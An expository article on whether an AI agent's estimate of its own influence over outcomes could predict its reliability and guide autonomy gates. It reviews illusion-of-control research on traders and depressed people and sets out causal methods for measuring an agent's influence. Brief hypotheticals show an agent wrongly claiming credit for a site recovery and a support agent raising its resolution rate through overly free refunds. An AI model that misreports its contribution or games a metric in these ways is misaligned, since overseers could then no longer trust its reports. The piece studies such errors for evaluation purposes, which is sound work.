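# Self-estimated influence as a predictor of AI agent reliability

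## The trader study and the question it raises about AI agents

Self-estimated influence is a person's or AI system's own statement of how much its actions change an outcome. In a study of financial traders, those who overstated their influence in a simple computer task also tended to do worse at their jobs. If something similar holds for AI systems that act on their own, simply asking one how much difference it made could help people decide whether to trust it with unsupervised work. Most research on AI agents provides only indirect evidence on this, because it measures how likely an agent says it is to succeed, not how much it says its actions change the outcome.

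The trader result comes from *Trading on illusions* (Fenton-O'Creevy, Nicholson and colleagues, 2003), which reported on 107 traders in four organisations. "Traders" is slightly loose, because *The Illusion of Control* (2014), by the investment firm Alpha Architect, breaks the 107 down into 52 traders, 40 trader managers and 15 senior managers, all from investment banks in London.

Each trader watched a line on a screen that started at zero and moved up or down every half-second for 50 seconds. The researchers told the traders that pressing the keys Z, X or C might affect the line, and afterwards each trader rated how much influence the key presses had had. The keys had no effect, because the line followed a predetermined path. Some traders realised this, while others were convinced they had been in full control. A trader's rating therefore measured how much they overestimated their influence.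 De Palma (2007), in *Illusion of Control*, reproduces these details from a column by Mark Gilbert of Bloomberg.

The psychologist Ellen Langer described this illusion of control in 1975. She defined it as expecting personal success with a probability "inappropriately higher than the objective probability would warrant" (as given in Filippin and Crosetto, 2016). Langer wrote that people may claim to accept chance, but they "behave as though chance events are subject to control" (quoted in Makridakis and Moleskis, *The costs and benefits of positive illusions*, 2015).

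Traders who claimed more influence over the line got lower ratings from their managers and had lower total pay. Both associations were statistically significant, and Fenton-O'Creevy and colleagues concluded that the illusion is maladaptive, at least in trading.

The best guide to the size of the association is a later paper by the same four researchers from the same project, *Noise trading and the management of operational risk* (Willman, Fenton-O'Creevy and colleagues, 2006). They regressed total pay on the illusion score, experience, job level, education and five personality traits. The standardised coefficient on the illusion score was −0.28, meaning that a trader one standard deviation higher on the illusion earned 0.28 standard deviations less than a trader who was alike in the other respects. Extraversion had a coefficient of the same size (−0.28), while experience (0.44) and neuroticism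 (−0.42) had larger ones. The estimate for the illusion score is quite imprecise. Only 64 traders had personality data, and the coefficient was significant at the 5% level but not the 1% level, which implies a 95% confidence interval from close to zero to about −0.5 or a little beyond. Because the estimate also comes from a smaller group than the 107, it indicates only the rough size of the 2003 association.

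Accounts of the managers' ratings conflict. In Gilbert's column, as De Palma reproduces it, the researchers report that the illusion was negatively associated with pay and desk profits, "but not risk management, analytical ability or people skills". In their 2006 paper, however, Willman and colleagues write that the illusion was associated with lower ratings for risk management and market analysis. The paper probably deserves more weight, since the other quotation passed through a columnist and a blog. Neither account reports an association with people skills. If the ratings for risk management and analysis did fall, that is mildly reassuring, because a manager who simply disliked a trader would presumably have marked down people skills as well.

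### Why nobody could underrate their control

The study can't show that traders who underrate their control do better. Collins (2016) points out in *The illusion of the illusion of control* that in experiments of this kind, people who have no control can only overestimate it, because it is impossible to believe that you have less than none. On the trader task, the lowest possible answer was also the correct one, so the traders who did better at work were those who overestimated their control over the line less.

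This makes it impossible to tell accuracy from modesty (giving low estimates, whether or not they are accurate). Suppose one trader tries each key, sees that nothing follows, and answers "none", while another habitually plays down their part in everything and answers "none" without paying attention. Both get a perfect score. If the keys did move the chart, the careful trader would presumably notice, and the modest one would guess too low, as people generally tend to when they have a lot of control. The trader task had no chart that the keys moved, so we can't tell from its data whether careful checking or habitual modesty went with better pay.

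### What the correlation leaves open

The researchers argue that the illusion causes poor trading because people who feel in control see less risk and so take more of it. Kubińska, Czupryna and colleagues (2018), in *Technical analysis gives you courage, but not money*, quote the 2003 paper as adding that such people become insensitive to feedback and learn less from it. Willman and colleagues suggest that the illusion goes with overconfidence, which may lead to trading too often. These explanations are plausible, but Willman and colleagues say they had no hard data on how trading frequency and risk exposure related to success. The steps between the illusion and poor trading are therefore conjecture, at least for these traders.

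Causation could also run from job performance to the illusion, for example if success makes traders feel more in control. In the two experiments of *Inducing illusory control ensures persistence when rewards fade*, participants' illusory sense of control over a light bulb rose with how often it lit. The frequency of success accounted for 14% of the variation in their ratings of control in one experiment and 49% in the other. If trading works the same way, a run of good years should make a trader more prone to the illusion, which would produce a positive correlation with pay. The correlation among traders was negative, so this effect can't explain it and may have masked part of the negative relationship.

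A more worrying version is that distress strengthens the illusion of control. The Open University's *Improved decision-making for traders and private investors in financial markets*, which summarises work by Fenton-O'Creevy's group there, describes the illusion as a bias that arises from avoiding negative emotion. A trader who is losing money has plenty of negative emotion to avoid, and might cling harder to the belief that pressing keys helps. The study's timing doesn't rule this out, because the pay figures in the sample profile that Willman and colleagues print are for the year before the study. The illusion score was therefore correlated with pay the traders had already received, and strictly speaking did not predict it.

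Pay is a rough measure of skill. At these banks the bonus depended on the results of the organisation, then of the team, and then of the individual. The researchers asked every manager they interviewed how bonuses were calculated, and none could give a specific procedure. Managers could consider how much a trader shared information or contributed to the team, and a person who claims less credit might do well on these without being a better trader. Pay also differed between banks. At one, 21 of the 38 participants earned more than £500,000, and at another only 2 of 25 did. The 2006 regression has no term for the bank, so if illusion scores also differed between banks, some of the association could come from where people worked. Random noise in pay would instead make the measured link weaker than the real one. It is unclear which effect is larger.

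The illusion score also contains some noise. *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur* found that people who wrongly reported control were often responding to coincidences between their actions and the outcomes. Simulated observers who were sensitive to such coincidences, and had no other bias, showed the same illusions. The line in the trader task moved about a hundred times, and a trader who happened to press X just before several rises had some evidence, though misleading, that X worked. A score from one round therefore reflects luck as well as any lasting tendency to overrate oneself, and repeated rounds would help to separate the two.

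### The part of the design worth copying

Whatever one makes of the correlation, the researchers measured the illusion well. They used a separate task in which every trader had the same true influence, and the researchers knew what it was. Any difference between two traders' answers therefore had to come from how they judged their influence or from the coincidences just described. If the researchers had instead asked the traders how much they had influenced their desk's profits, a high answer could have reflected either skill or self-deception, since good traders probably do influence profits more than bad ones. Nobody would have known the right answer for any particular trader.

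In the later study, Kubińska and colleagues could give professional traders only a questionnaire, for organisational reasons. They measured the illusion of control by how strongly the traders agreed with three statements, including "I control my personal finances". Someone who strongly agrees with that may be right, and a researcher who doesn't know how much control the person actually has can't tell whether their confidence is an illusion.

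Researchers could fairly easily build the same kind of task for an AI system and set the true influence at levels other than zero. This would improve on the original task, because an agent could then underestimate its influence as well as overestimate it.

### From traders to AI agents

An AI agent is a computer program that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running code, editing files, sending messages or placing orders. It reads the result of each action and chooses its next step with little or no human direction. Most current agents rely on a large language model, a system that can generate both text and commands for other software.

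An agent's influence on an outcome is how much its action changes the probability of that outcome compared with an alternative, such as doing nothing. The alternative has to be stated because the amount of influence depends on it. Sending a reminder may matter a great deal compared with sending nothing, but hardly at all if a colleague was about to send the same one. Predicted success is the agent's stated probability that a task it attempts will end well, whatever the cause.

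These two quantities are easy to confuse. Langer defined the illusion of control in terms of the probability of success, but the traders rated their influence. The difference matters little in a game of pure chance, because a player who expects to beat the odds more or less has to believe in some influence that isn't there, but in ordinary work the two can differ widely.

Suppose an operator asks an agent to bring a crashed website back online. The site's hosting software already restarts it automatically, and this works within five minutes 98 times out of 100. When the agent also issues a restart command, the site comes back 99 times out of 100. An agent that predicts a 99% chance of success is correct, but its influence is only one percentage point. If it then reports that the site came back because of its command, it is under an illusion of control that a test of predicted success alone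 would not detect.

Reliability means behaving consistently, withstanding small changes in conditions, failing predictably and keeping failures mild. It differs from average performance. An agent that completes 95 jobs out of 100 but wipes a customer database in one of the other five is unreliable despite its high success rate. This difference is one weakness in the analogy with traders, because their pay and managers' ratings are closer to measures of overall performance.

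An autonomy gate is a rule that lets an agent act alone only when some signal passes a threshold, and otherwise makes it stop or hand the decision to a person. The banks in the trader study had an informal autonomy gate. Willman and colleagues found that managers stepped in when they knew a trader was losing money and gave considerable autonomy to traders who were in profit. The signal was profit, which can come from luck. An agent's estimate of its own influence might be a better signal, or at least an additional one, because it might reveal that the agent misunderstands the situation before that misunderstanding leads to losses.

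An experiment could test whether AI agents that estimate their own influence more accurately are also more reliable. The tester would give a range of agents the same set of tasks, with their true influence over the outcome fixed at several levels, identically for every agent. Each agent would estimate how much it had influenced the outcome, and the tester would record the size and direction of its errors. The tester would then measure how reliably the same agents do different, realistic work. Because the estimates would come first, a positive result would show that smaller errors predict later reliability, which the trader study could not show.

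The more reliable agents may be those that estimate their own influence accurately, or those that estimate it modestly. A direct copy of the trader task could not distinguish these hypotheses, because true influence is zero there and an agent that habitually disclaims credit would get a perfect score. The hypotheses make different predictions when true influence is high, because a low estimate is then modest but wrong.

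A positive result would also have to hold after controlling for general ability, much as the 2006 regression controlled for experience and job level. More capable models might be better at both judging their influence and doing the work, in which case the estimate would add nothing to an ordinary capability test. The estimate would also need to add information beyond predicted success, which is easier to collect and check.

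Even then, a gate would need more evidence than a result like the trader study's. That study compared people with one another, but a gate has to determine whether a particular agent should take a particular action now, and an agent that judges its influence well on average may still misjudge the case in front of it. The effect may also be too small. If the plain correlation between illusion and pay were also about −0.28, and both were normally distributed, then picking the trader with the lower illusion score from a random pair would identify the better-paid one about 59 times in 100. That might be of some use in hiring, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised on a production database.

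## Whether low or accurate estimates serve people better

A test of self-estimated influence should reward accuracy rather than modesty, because people who have a lot of control often underestimate it. There is less evidence about how much harm comes from overestimating or underestimating control, since most experiments measure only the judgment.

### Errors in both directions

Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011) proposed in *Keeping the illusion of control under control* that people estimate their control imperfectly, so they tend to overestimate it when they have little and underestimate it when they have a lot. On this view, the illusion looked general because earlier researchers concentrated on situations where people had little control.

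Collins describes an experiment in which participants clicked a mouse to change the colour of a screen. The click worked 0%, 15%, 85% or 100% of the time. Participants overrated their control at 0% and 15% and underrated it at 85%. They were accurate at 100%, perhaps because a click that never fails is easy to recognise.

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) uses a model of quiz scores to explain why people might guess too high or too low. People combine what they expected beforehand with noisy evidence about what happened, so their estimate falls between the two. For example, a student who leaves a test feeling that every answer was right will suspect that the feeling is partly a fluke and guess a somewhat lower score.

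The same reasoning applies to control. Suppose a person expects about 50% control before starting, and gives that expectation a weight of 0.4 and the evidence a weight of 0.6. On average, their answer will be:

estimate = 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × true control

With no control they answer 20%, which is 20 points too high, and with 90% control they answer 74%, which is 16 points too low. Neither error comes from a wish to feel powerful or humble. If the expectation and the noise are both normally distributed, Bayes's rule gives these weights when the noise has two-thirds of the variance of the expectation. Less noisy evidence would bring both answers closer to the truth. Moore and Healy point out that such an estimate is the best available to the person making it, and looks distorted only to a researcher who knows the true figure.

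This person can be compared with two modest ones. One always answers "none", and the other senses how much control they have but claims only half of it.

| How the person answers | True control 0% | True control 50% | True control 90% | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards 50% | 20% | 50% | 74% | 12 points |
| Always answers "none" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 47 points |
| Claims half | 0% | 25% | 45% | 23 points |
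| Accurate | 0% | 50% | 90% | 0 points |

A test with only zero-control cases shows just the first column of answers. In that column, the accurate person ties with both modest people, and the person who leans towards 50% comes last, despite being closer to the truth overall than either modest person. Adding more zero-control cases would produce the same tie.

### Whether the finding holds up

Other researchers have disputed the data in some of Gino's other papers, so it matters who handled the data for *Keeping The Illusion Of Control Under Control*. On the paper's Many Co-Authors page, which collects answers from Gino's collaborators, Moore reports that Gino helped collect the data for all three studies and handled all the data files. He says he never had the raw data and isn't sure whether the data needed to reproduce the results are available. Sharek gave no information. In an April 2024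 note, Moore adds that the results of a direct replication of the second study "largely replicate" the original. Moore is not neutral, but the replication was preregistered and its data and code are public, so others can check it.

Studies conducted without Gino also support the basic claim. For *Judgment of Contingency and the Cognitive Functioning of Clinical Depressives*, Cobbs (1990) tested 24 psychiatric staff, 24 inpatients with depression and 24 with schizophrenia. Each completed five tasks of 30 trials, pressing or not pressing a button to make a light appear. People overrated their control when it was low and underrated it when it was high, even though Cobbs paid for accurate judgments in three of the five tasks. Moore and Healy cite two more studies, from 1965 and 1979, in which people underrated high control. The claim therefore holds without the 2011 data, although the typical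 size of the error is less certain.

In *Brain Networks Responsible for Sense of Agency*, 16 people judged how much they controlled a virtual hand on a screen. When their true control was 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, their average answers were 15%, 22%, 63%, 89% and 97%. They slightly underrated full control but clearly overrated 75%, which a pull towards 50% can't explain. A pull towards a higher figure doesn't fit well either, because the overestimate should then have been smaller at 75% than at 50%, and it was slightly larger. With so few people, this second mismatch could be noise. Still, it would be unwise to assume that everyone leans towards the middle of the scale, or that one correction suits every task.

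### Depressive realism

If people who think little of their own influence also judged it more accurately, a low estimate might be a usable sign of good judgment. Many psychologists have believed that depressed people are more accurate in this way. The idea, known as depressive realism, goes back to experiments that Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson published in 1979.

Students chose whether to press a button, saw whether a green light came on, and then judged how much control they had. *Testing for depressive realism in a clinically depressed sample* (2018) defines true control in such tasks as the chance of the light after a press minus its chance without one. If the light comes on in 75% of rounds with a press and 25% without, control is 50 percentage points. This matches the definition of an AI agent's influence, with "not pressing" as the stated alternative.

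Alloy and Abramson tested 144 depressed and 144 nondepressed students, according to *Moderately more than you wanted to know depressive realism*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The depressed students accurately judged their control over a light in all four experiments. When the light came on regardless of what they did, the nondepressed students overrated their control if it came on often or if they wanted it to. They underrated their control when they had some but the outcome was unwelcome. The original claim was about accuracy, which is more interesting than a finding that depressed people give low estimates.

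Later evidence gives much weaker support for depressive realism. The LessWrong post quotes a 2012 meta-analysis by Moore and Fresco (a different Moore) of 75 studies with 7,305 participants. The overall difference between depressed and nondepressed people was 0.07 standard deviations, and only 0.03 in studies that could compare answers with an objective standard. Both groups erred on the positive side.

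Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, ran a preregistered study with 246 online workers and 134 students. Everyone played 40 rounds of a button-and-light task in one of three conditions. In two conditions the button did nothing, and the light came on in a quarter of the rounds in one and three-quarters in the other. In the third, participants had some control, and the light came on three-quarters of the time after a press. They found no evidence that people with more depressive symptoms had a weaker illusion of control or were less overconfident about their scores on an intelligence test.

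The university's press release, reprinted in Neuroscience News as *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic*, reports that online participants who were more depressed overrated their control, possibly because of anxiety. Cobbs had also found that depressed inpatients were no more accurate. In the release, Moore warns that it would be a mistake for a manager to hire a depressed person in the hope of better judgment. A tester might make a similar mistake by preferring an AI agent because it habitually plays down its effects.

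Part of the original effect may come from how the task presents evidence. *Accounting for individual differences in human associative learning* describes experiments by Msetfi and colleagues in which the effect appeared only when the light came on often and the gaps between rounds were long. During a gap, nobody can press the button and the light never comes on. Suppose a person skips the button in 20 rounds and the light comes on in 15 of them, the same 75% as after a press, so the person has no control over it. If they also count 20 moments in the gaps, they have seen the light in only 15 of 40 cases without a press, or 37.5%, and pressing seems to add 37.5 points. On that reading, the nondepressed students were judging correctly from a larger set of observations than the experimenters intended. A fair test has to make clear which moments count as cases without a press.

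### Being too sure of what one knows

An experimental market offers better evidence about earnings, but it concerns a different mistake. In *Judgmental overconfidence, self-monitoring and trading performance in an experimental financial market*, Biais, Hilton and colleagues (2004) studied 245 students from Toulouse University and the London Business School. An earlier version, *Psychological Traits and Trading Strategies*, covered 184 students.

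Several weeks before trading, the students answered ten questions, such as how old Martin Luther King was when he died. For each they gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the answer, but only 36% of the ranges did. Moore and Healy call this overprecision, or too much certainty about what one knows. They distinguish it from overestimation, which includes overrating one's control, and from overplacement, wrongly believing oneself better than others.

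The students then traded an asset that was equally likely to be worth 50, 240 or 490 units. As a private clue, half the traders learned one of the two values the asset did not have, and the rest learned the other. When the opening price was close to 240, the asset was worth 240 only 52% of the time. Traders whose clue left 240 possible could conclude from such a price that the asset was worth 240, and lose money to traders who knew it was not.

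Students with more overprecision earned lower profits, mainly because of these traps. The effect was significant for men and absent for women, although the two groups had chosen almost equally poor ranges (37% and 34% contained the answer). Because the students took the quiz first, its scores predicted later losses, which the illusion scores in the trader study could not do.

That is encouraging for the general idea of using a separate task to predict performance, but it is weak evidence about influence. Biais and colleagues cite a study by Régner and colleagues that found no correlation between overprecision and the illusion of control. The quiz is also weak evidence about excessive caution, because only one student gave ranges wide enough to contain all ten answers. Two others gave ranges that contained nine, the number expected at 90% certainty. Someone who gave absurdly wide ranges would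 have received the lowest possible overconfidence score.

### Why people see control that isn't there

One explanation for the illusion of control is that people respond to chance coincidences. *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur* reports an experiment in which 48 people moved a hand in a circle while watching a dot. On half of 300 trials the dot followed the hand, and on the other half it replayed a movement from an earlier trial. People claimed control on 88% of the trials where they had it and 36% of those where they didn't. A model in which people respond only to how closely the replay happens to resemble their own movement explained 66.5% of the variation in how strong the illusion was. Adding a general tendency to claim control raised this to 66.9%, which was not a significant improvement.

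People make such mistakes more easily when they succeed often. Cobbs's participants, like those in the light-bulb experiments, seemed to base their estimates on how often the light came on, and *The relationship between mood state and perceived control in contingency learning* reports the same pattern across several studies.

Acting too often adds to the problem. According to *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect*, people who press a button more often see more coincidences between pressing and a light coming on, while depressed participants press less and may avoid the illusion of control just for that reason. People who press often also learn little about what happens when they don't. Suppose the light tends to come on in three-quarters of rounds whether or not someone presses, and a person presses in 36 of 40 rounds. The light should come on in three of the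 other four. If by chance it comes on in only two, it has come on 75% of the time with a press and 50% without, so the button appears to give 25 points of control. If the person had pressed in only 20 rounds, one missing light in the other 20 would make a difference of only 5 points.

A second explanation is that some overestimation is useful. Gossner and Steiner (2018), in *On the Cost of Misperception*, start from the observation that a wrong belief does harm only if it changes a choice. They imagine a person who can't remember exactly how likely they are to have a lot of control, and who must settle on a way of remembering it before knowing which decisions will come up. A small error is less likely to change which option looks best when control is high, because the options then usually differ more in value than when control is low. Since some error is unavoidable, the person loses less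 on average by overestimating, because close calls are rarer at higher estimates.

Their formula for the expected loss is L(p, q) = ∫ₚ^q v″(s)(s − p) ds, where p is the true probability of having high control and q is the probability the person believes. v″(s) is larger when close calls are more common at belief s, or when more is at stake in them. For example, suppose v″(s) = 2(1 − s), which falls as s rises, and p = 0.5. The expected loss is then about 0.015 if the person believes 0.7 and about 0.025 if they believe 0.3, so the underestimate causes about 70% more loss than an overestimate of the same size.

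The argument is sound given its assumptions, but it doesn't favour optimism in every case. If close calls became more common as control increased, the same mathematics would favour underestimates. The argument also concerns what helps the person making the choices. A supervisor deciding how far to trust that person would still want an undistorted estimate, and could add a safety margin afterwards.

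The little evidence on actual consequences points both ways. In *Let me take the wheel*, Tobias-Webb, Limbrick-Oldfield and colleagues (2017) let 78 students pay 10 pence to move the winning section of a card wheel. Paying could not help, because the experimenters had fixed the number of wins in advance. Students who claimed more control in a separate button-and-light task paid more often, so overrating control went with a small loss. By contrast, *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur* cites models of learning in which pessimists miss rewards they could have had, while people with exaggerated beliefs do not suffer. Which mistake is worse probably depends on how much people lose by acting. In *Illusions of Control*, on his website LearnMoore, Moore notes that people press lift buttons that do nothing, which is harmless, but some also refuse medical treatment because they believe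 good thoughts can cure cancer.

### What a fair test has to vary

A test should set true control at several levels, from none to nearly total, and reward answers at every level for being close to the truth. The tester also has to vary the success rate independently of control. If the light comes on 40% of the time with a press and 10% without, control is 30 points, the same as if the figures were 90% and 60%. Someone who judges control by success will give a higher answer in the second case, and a test in which success and control always rise together would not reveal this error. Each person should see plenty of rounds in which they don't act and know which rounds count.

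Asking for the estimate directly is safer than inferring it from behaviour. In Langer's lottery experiment, people demanded more money for tickets they had chosen themselves. But Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) note that people may have been reluctant to part with those tickets even if they didn't think them more likely to win.

Finally, the tester should not let overestimates and underestimates cancel out. The person in the table who leans towards 50% has errors of +20, 0 and −16 points. These average about +1, which looks almost perfect. Plotting each person's answers against true control avoids this. An accurate person's answers rise one point for every point of true control, while the answers of the person who leans towards 50% rise only 0.6 points. Someone who gives the same answer every time produces a flat line, whether that answer is "none" or "total".

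## Measuring how much an agent really influenced an outcome

Testers need to know an agent's true influence to score its estimate of that influence. In the trader study, researchers knew the true value because they had built it into the task. In more realistic tasks, nobody knows the value in advance, and measuring it takes considerably more data than measuring success.

### The definition

For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, influence is a difference between two probabilities:

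influence = P(outcome | do(agent acts)) − P(outcome | do(baseline))

The "do" is standard notation in causal inference and means that someone sets the action from outside instead of letting the agent choose it.

Suppose a company uses an agent to answer support tickets. When the agent replies, customers mark 80% of tickets as resolved within a week. When nobody replies, they still mark 75% as resolved, because many find the answer themselves. The agent's influence is 80 − 75 = 5 percentage points. If the agent predicts an 80% chance of success on every ticket, its predictions match the success rate. But if it also attributes every resolved ticket to its own reply, it estimates its influence at 80 points, which is 75 too high.

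Influence in this sense is an average, so different patterns can produce the same value. The agent might rescue 5 tickets in every 100 and spoil none, or rescue 15 and spoil 10.

### Why logs of past choices mislead

Comparing the tickets an agent chose to answer with those it left alone doesn't reliably measure its influence if the agent chooses partly by difficulty. Suppose there are 1,000 easy tickets, of which 95% will be resolved whatever anyone does, and 1,000 hard ones, of which 55% will be. An agent with no influence answers 800 of the easy tickets and 200 of the hard ones. Of the tickets it answered, 87% are resolved, compared with 63% of the rest, so it appears to have an influence of 24 points. An agent that treats its own choices as evidence of what they cause would make the same mistake.

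*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) gives a real example from 24,000 agent runs in which attackers tried to trick the agents into unsafe actions. Among the successful attacks that could be classified, 84.9% reached the agent through a response from an online service, about the same as that route's 84.6% share of the classified test tasks. After adjustment for the type of attack and the behaviour it aimed at, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data show no clear difference between routes.

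Having a language model read the log and name the cause doesn't solve the problem either. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports that the best methods identified the decisive step only about 14% of the time on Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs. Part of the difficulty is that an item's apparent usefulness can be a poor guide to its effect. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) describes deleting one document at a time from a search agent's results and replaying the search from that step. How useful a document looked on its own did not predict how much it mattered to the search.

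### Choosing the outcome and the baseline

The outcome should be something the agent can't bring about just by declaring it. If the agent can close tickets, its influence on "ticket closed" may be close to 100 points and mean very little. Shah recommends using fixed rules rather than a model's judgment to decide whether a run succeeded, because the model adds its own errors.

The baseline matters at least as much. With made-up figures for the alternatives, the same support agent could have any of these influences:

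| Baseline | Resolved under the baseline | Agent's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody replies | 75% | +5 points |
| A script sends a link to the help page | 78% | +2 points |
| A cheaper AI agent replies | 79% | +1 point |
| A person replies | 86% | −6 points |

Each of these is a valid measure of influence, and the right one depends on the decision. Comparing the agent with nobody replying shows whether its work matters at all, and comparing it with the script shows whether a complicated system is worth paying for. The last row is the relevant one for deciding whether to hand a ticket to a person. By that measure, the agent does harm on average, even though it succeeds 80% of the time.

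"Doing nothing" also needs to be defined. If an unanswered ticket stays in a queue and a colleague picks it up the next day, the baseline is a slower human reply. An agent asked to estimate its influence needs to know which comparison the tester means.

### Random assignment

The most dependable way to measure influence on real tickets is to flip a coin for each one. The agent answers the tickets that come up heads, the baseline applies to the others, and the two groups then differ only by luck. The number of tickets needed in each group is approximately:

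n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level and the 0.84 to 80% power, so the study would detect a true 5-point influence four times in five. Halving the influence to be detected roughly quadruples the required sample size.

Even 1,090 tickets per group are too few to score an agent's estimate precisely. The margin of error on the difference is about ±3.5 points, so a measured influence of 5 points is compatible with a true influence anywhere from 1.5 to 8.5. A tester couldn't tell whether an agent that answers "2 points" or one that answers "8 points" is closer to the truth. Narrowing the margin to ±1 point takes about 13,350 tickets per group. Measuring the 80% success rate to within 3.5 points takes only about 500 tickets, which probably helps explain why researchers so often study predicted success rather than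 influence.

If the agent normally chooses which tickets to answer, the tester should record its choice before flipping the coin. Otherwise the experiment measures influence over all tickets, including ones the agent would have left alone. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, without further assumptions, passive observation and ordinary experiments can't show what an action would do in cases where the agent intended a different one. Its remedy is to randomise separately among cases where the agent intended the same action.

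*Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar design inside an agent's run. Each time a customer-support agent in a simulated shop proposes a tool call, such as cancelling an order, a coin flip decides whether the call goes ahead directly or a stronger model reviews it first. This measures the reviewer's influence. Using the coin flip to decide whether to carry out or block the agent's action would measure the agent's own influence.

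Their results show that an average over a group of tools can hide a larger effect from one of them. In a simulated phone environment, reviewing calls involving time and calculations raised the score by 1.8 points (interval −0.2 to 3.8). For the tool in that group that builds timestamps, the gain was 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). They examined dozens of groups without correcting for the number of comparisons, so the timestamp result is best treated as a lead to follow up.

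Randomisation can also work in live use. Arena, a platform that ranks AI models, randomly assigns the main model in each agent session and compares each model's results with a baseline, typically an even mix of the models on offer. A model with zero "net improvement" on this measure could still have a large influence compared with doing nothing.

### Reruns from a saved state

In a simulation, a tester can see what random assignment never shows, which is what would have happened to the same ticket under the other option. The tester saves the complete state just before the action and runs it forward twice, once with each option. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) uses this method in simulated physics, where the two branches have the same past and differ in one controlled change.

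Pairing can greatly reduce the data needed. Suppose each simulated ticket always ends the same way under a given action, and the agent rescues 5% of tickets and spoils none. Detecting the agent's influence then takes about 160 tickets, each run both ways, compared with about 2,180 under random assignment. The reduction is smaller if the agent also spoils some tickets, or if chance affects the two branches separately.

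Chance usually affects an agent's outcomes, because language models can respond differently to identical input. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) account for this with repeated runs and a placebo. They took 62 failed runs from a simulated back office and had other models choose one action in each to replace. The original agent then continued five times from each replacement. For the placebo, they replayed the agent's own action instead and again let it continue five times. When they chose the placebo step at random, 27.7% of continuations succeeded. Without the placebo, those recoveries would have been attributed to the correction.

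The best model's corrections raised the success rate by 51.3 points, with an interval from 40 to 63. The effect is clearly real, but an experiment with intervals this wide could not detect the support agent's 5-point influence. Results for individual cases are even noisier. One model's correction to one run led to no successes in five attempts, compared with three in five for the placebo, and a gap that size could easily arise by chance. Detecting a 5-point influence in a single saved state would take about 1,090 independent continuations per branch, while detecting a 50-point influence would take fewer than 20.

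Restoring a state is also easy to get slightly wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of an environment in which tools failed at random. Restored copies of the same state behaved identically to one another in all 24 cases, but they differed from the original run in 9 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 cases when they failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, and including it removed every difference. The error never changed the final grade, but a fixed program chose the actions in this test, not a language model. *RESCUE* (2026), a method for judging whether alarms about robots are worth acting on, takes a sensible precaution. Before using any results, it checks that a restored run reproduces the original when random disturbances are off.

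A more basic limit on reruns is that nobody can unsend an email to a real customer. Shah leaves tools with real side effects out of scope and uses mock versions, so the measured influence is only as realistic as the simulated customers.

### Delayed effects and side effects

The tester has to set how long to wait before recording the outcome. In the earlier crashed-website example, the agent's restart command had an influence of one point on recovery within five minutes. But if the automatic restart usually takes four minutes and the agent's takes twenty seconds, the command's influence on recovery within one minute could be 90 points. Both branches need the same deadline, as in *RESCUE*, where every branch ends when it succeeds or uses up the time remaining in the original run.

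When an outcome is measured long after an action, it also reflects what the agent did in between. Sawarni and colleagues therefore distinguish three effects: the effect of one review when later reviews remain random, its effect when no reviews follow, and the effect of reviewing every call of a given type throughout the run. The effects of individual reviews don't generally add up to the third, because an early review changes which calls the agent makes later. Similarly, if each of an agent's ten replies has an influence of 2 points, their combined influence may not be 20.

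Some effects of an agent's work appear only in later tasks, so a test that ends after each task misses them. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a test in which coding agents fix a series of bugs in the same software. The agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each one from a correct copy of the code, but 36.5% when they inherited the code as earlier fixes had left it. Compared with perfect earlier work, the inherited changes had an influence of −22.4 percentage points on later success.

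The tester needs to measure side effects as separate outcomes. If the support agent gets its extra 5 points by offering refunds too freely, it resolves more tickets but also raises the company's costs. The same formula can measure the effect on costs, with average cost in place of probability. Side effects can also distort the comparison. If the agent rewrites a help page that all customers read, tickets in the baseline group benefit too, and the measured difference understates the agent's influence. The tester could then randomise whole products or weeks instead of single tickets.

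### Credit among several agents

When agents work together, their separate influences need not add up to their joint influence. Suppose one agent sorts tickets and another writes replies, and that 75% of tickets are resolved when neither agent is used.

| | Only sorting | Only replying | Both | Loss from removing either one | Equal share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each needs the other | 75% | 75% | 80% | 5 points | 2.5 points |
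| Either is enough | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 points | 2.5 points |

Measuring influence by removing one agent at a time can give misleading totals when two agents together gain 5 points. If each agent needs the other, removing either one loses all 5 points, so their influences add up to 10. If either agent alone is enough, removing one changes nothing, so both appear to have had no influence.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, divides the gain by averaging what each agent adds over every order in which the agents could join. For the sorting agent S and the replying agent R:

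share of S = ½ [P(S alone) − P(neither)] + ½ [P(both) − P(R alone)]

This gives 2.5 points in both rows. Shah tested the method on an artificial failure that happened only if two steps both went wrong. The estimated shares were 0.44 and 0.45, which add up to nearly the correct total of 0.91, whereas changing one step at a time overcounted. The computation required grows quickly with the number of agents. Ten agents can be present or absent in 1,024 combinations, so Shah samples the orders at random.

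A Shapley share divides credit fairly, but it doesn't predict what would happen if someone switched an agent off. To check an agent's statement about its influence, it is better to hold the other agents' behavior fixed and count it as part of the baseline. The correct answer is then 5 points in the first row and zero in the second, provided the other agent is working.

### Empowerment

An older measure concerns what an agent could influence, whether or not it does. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, defined an agent's empowerment as the largest amount of information its actions could carry into its own later sensor readings:

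empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

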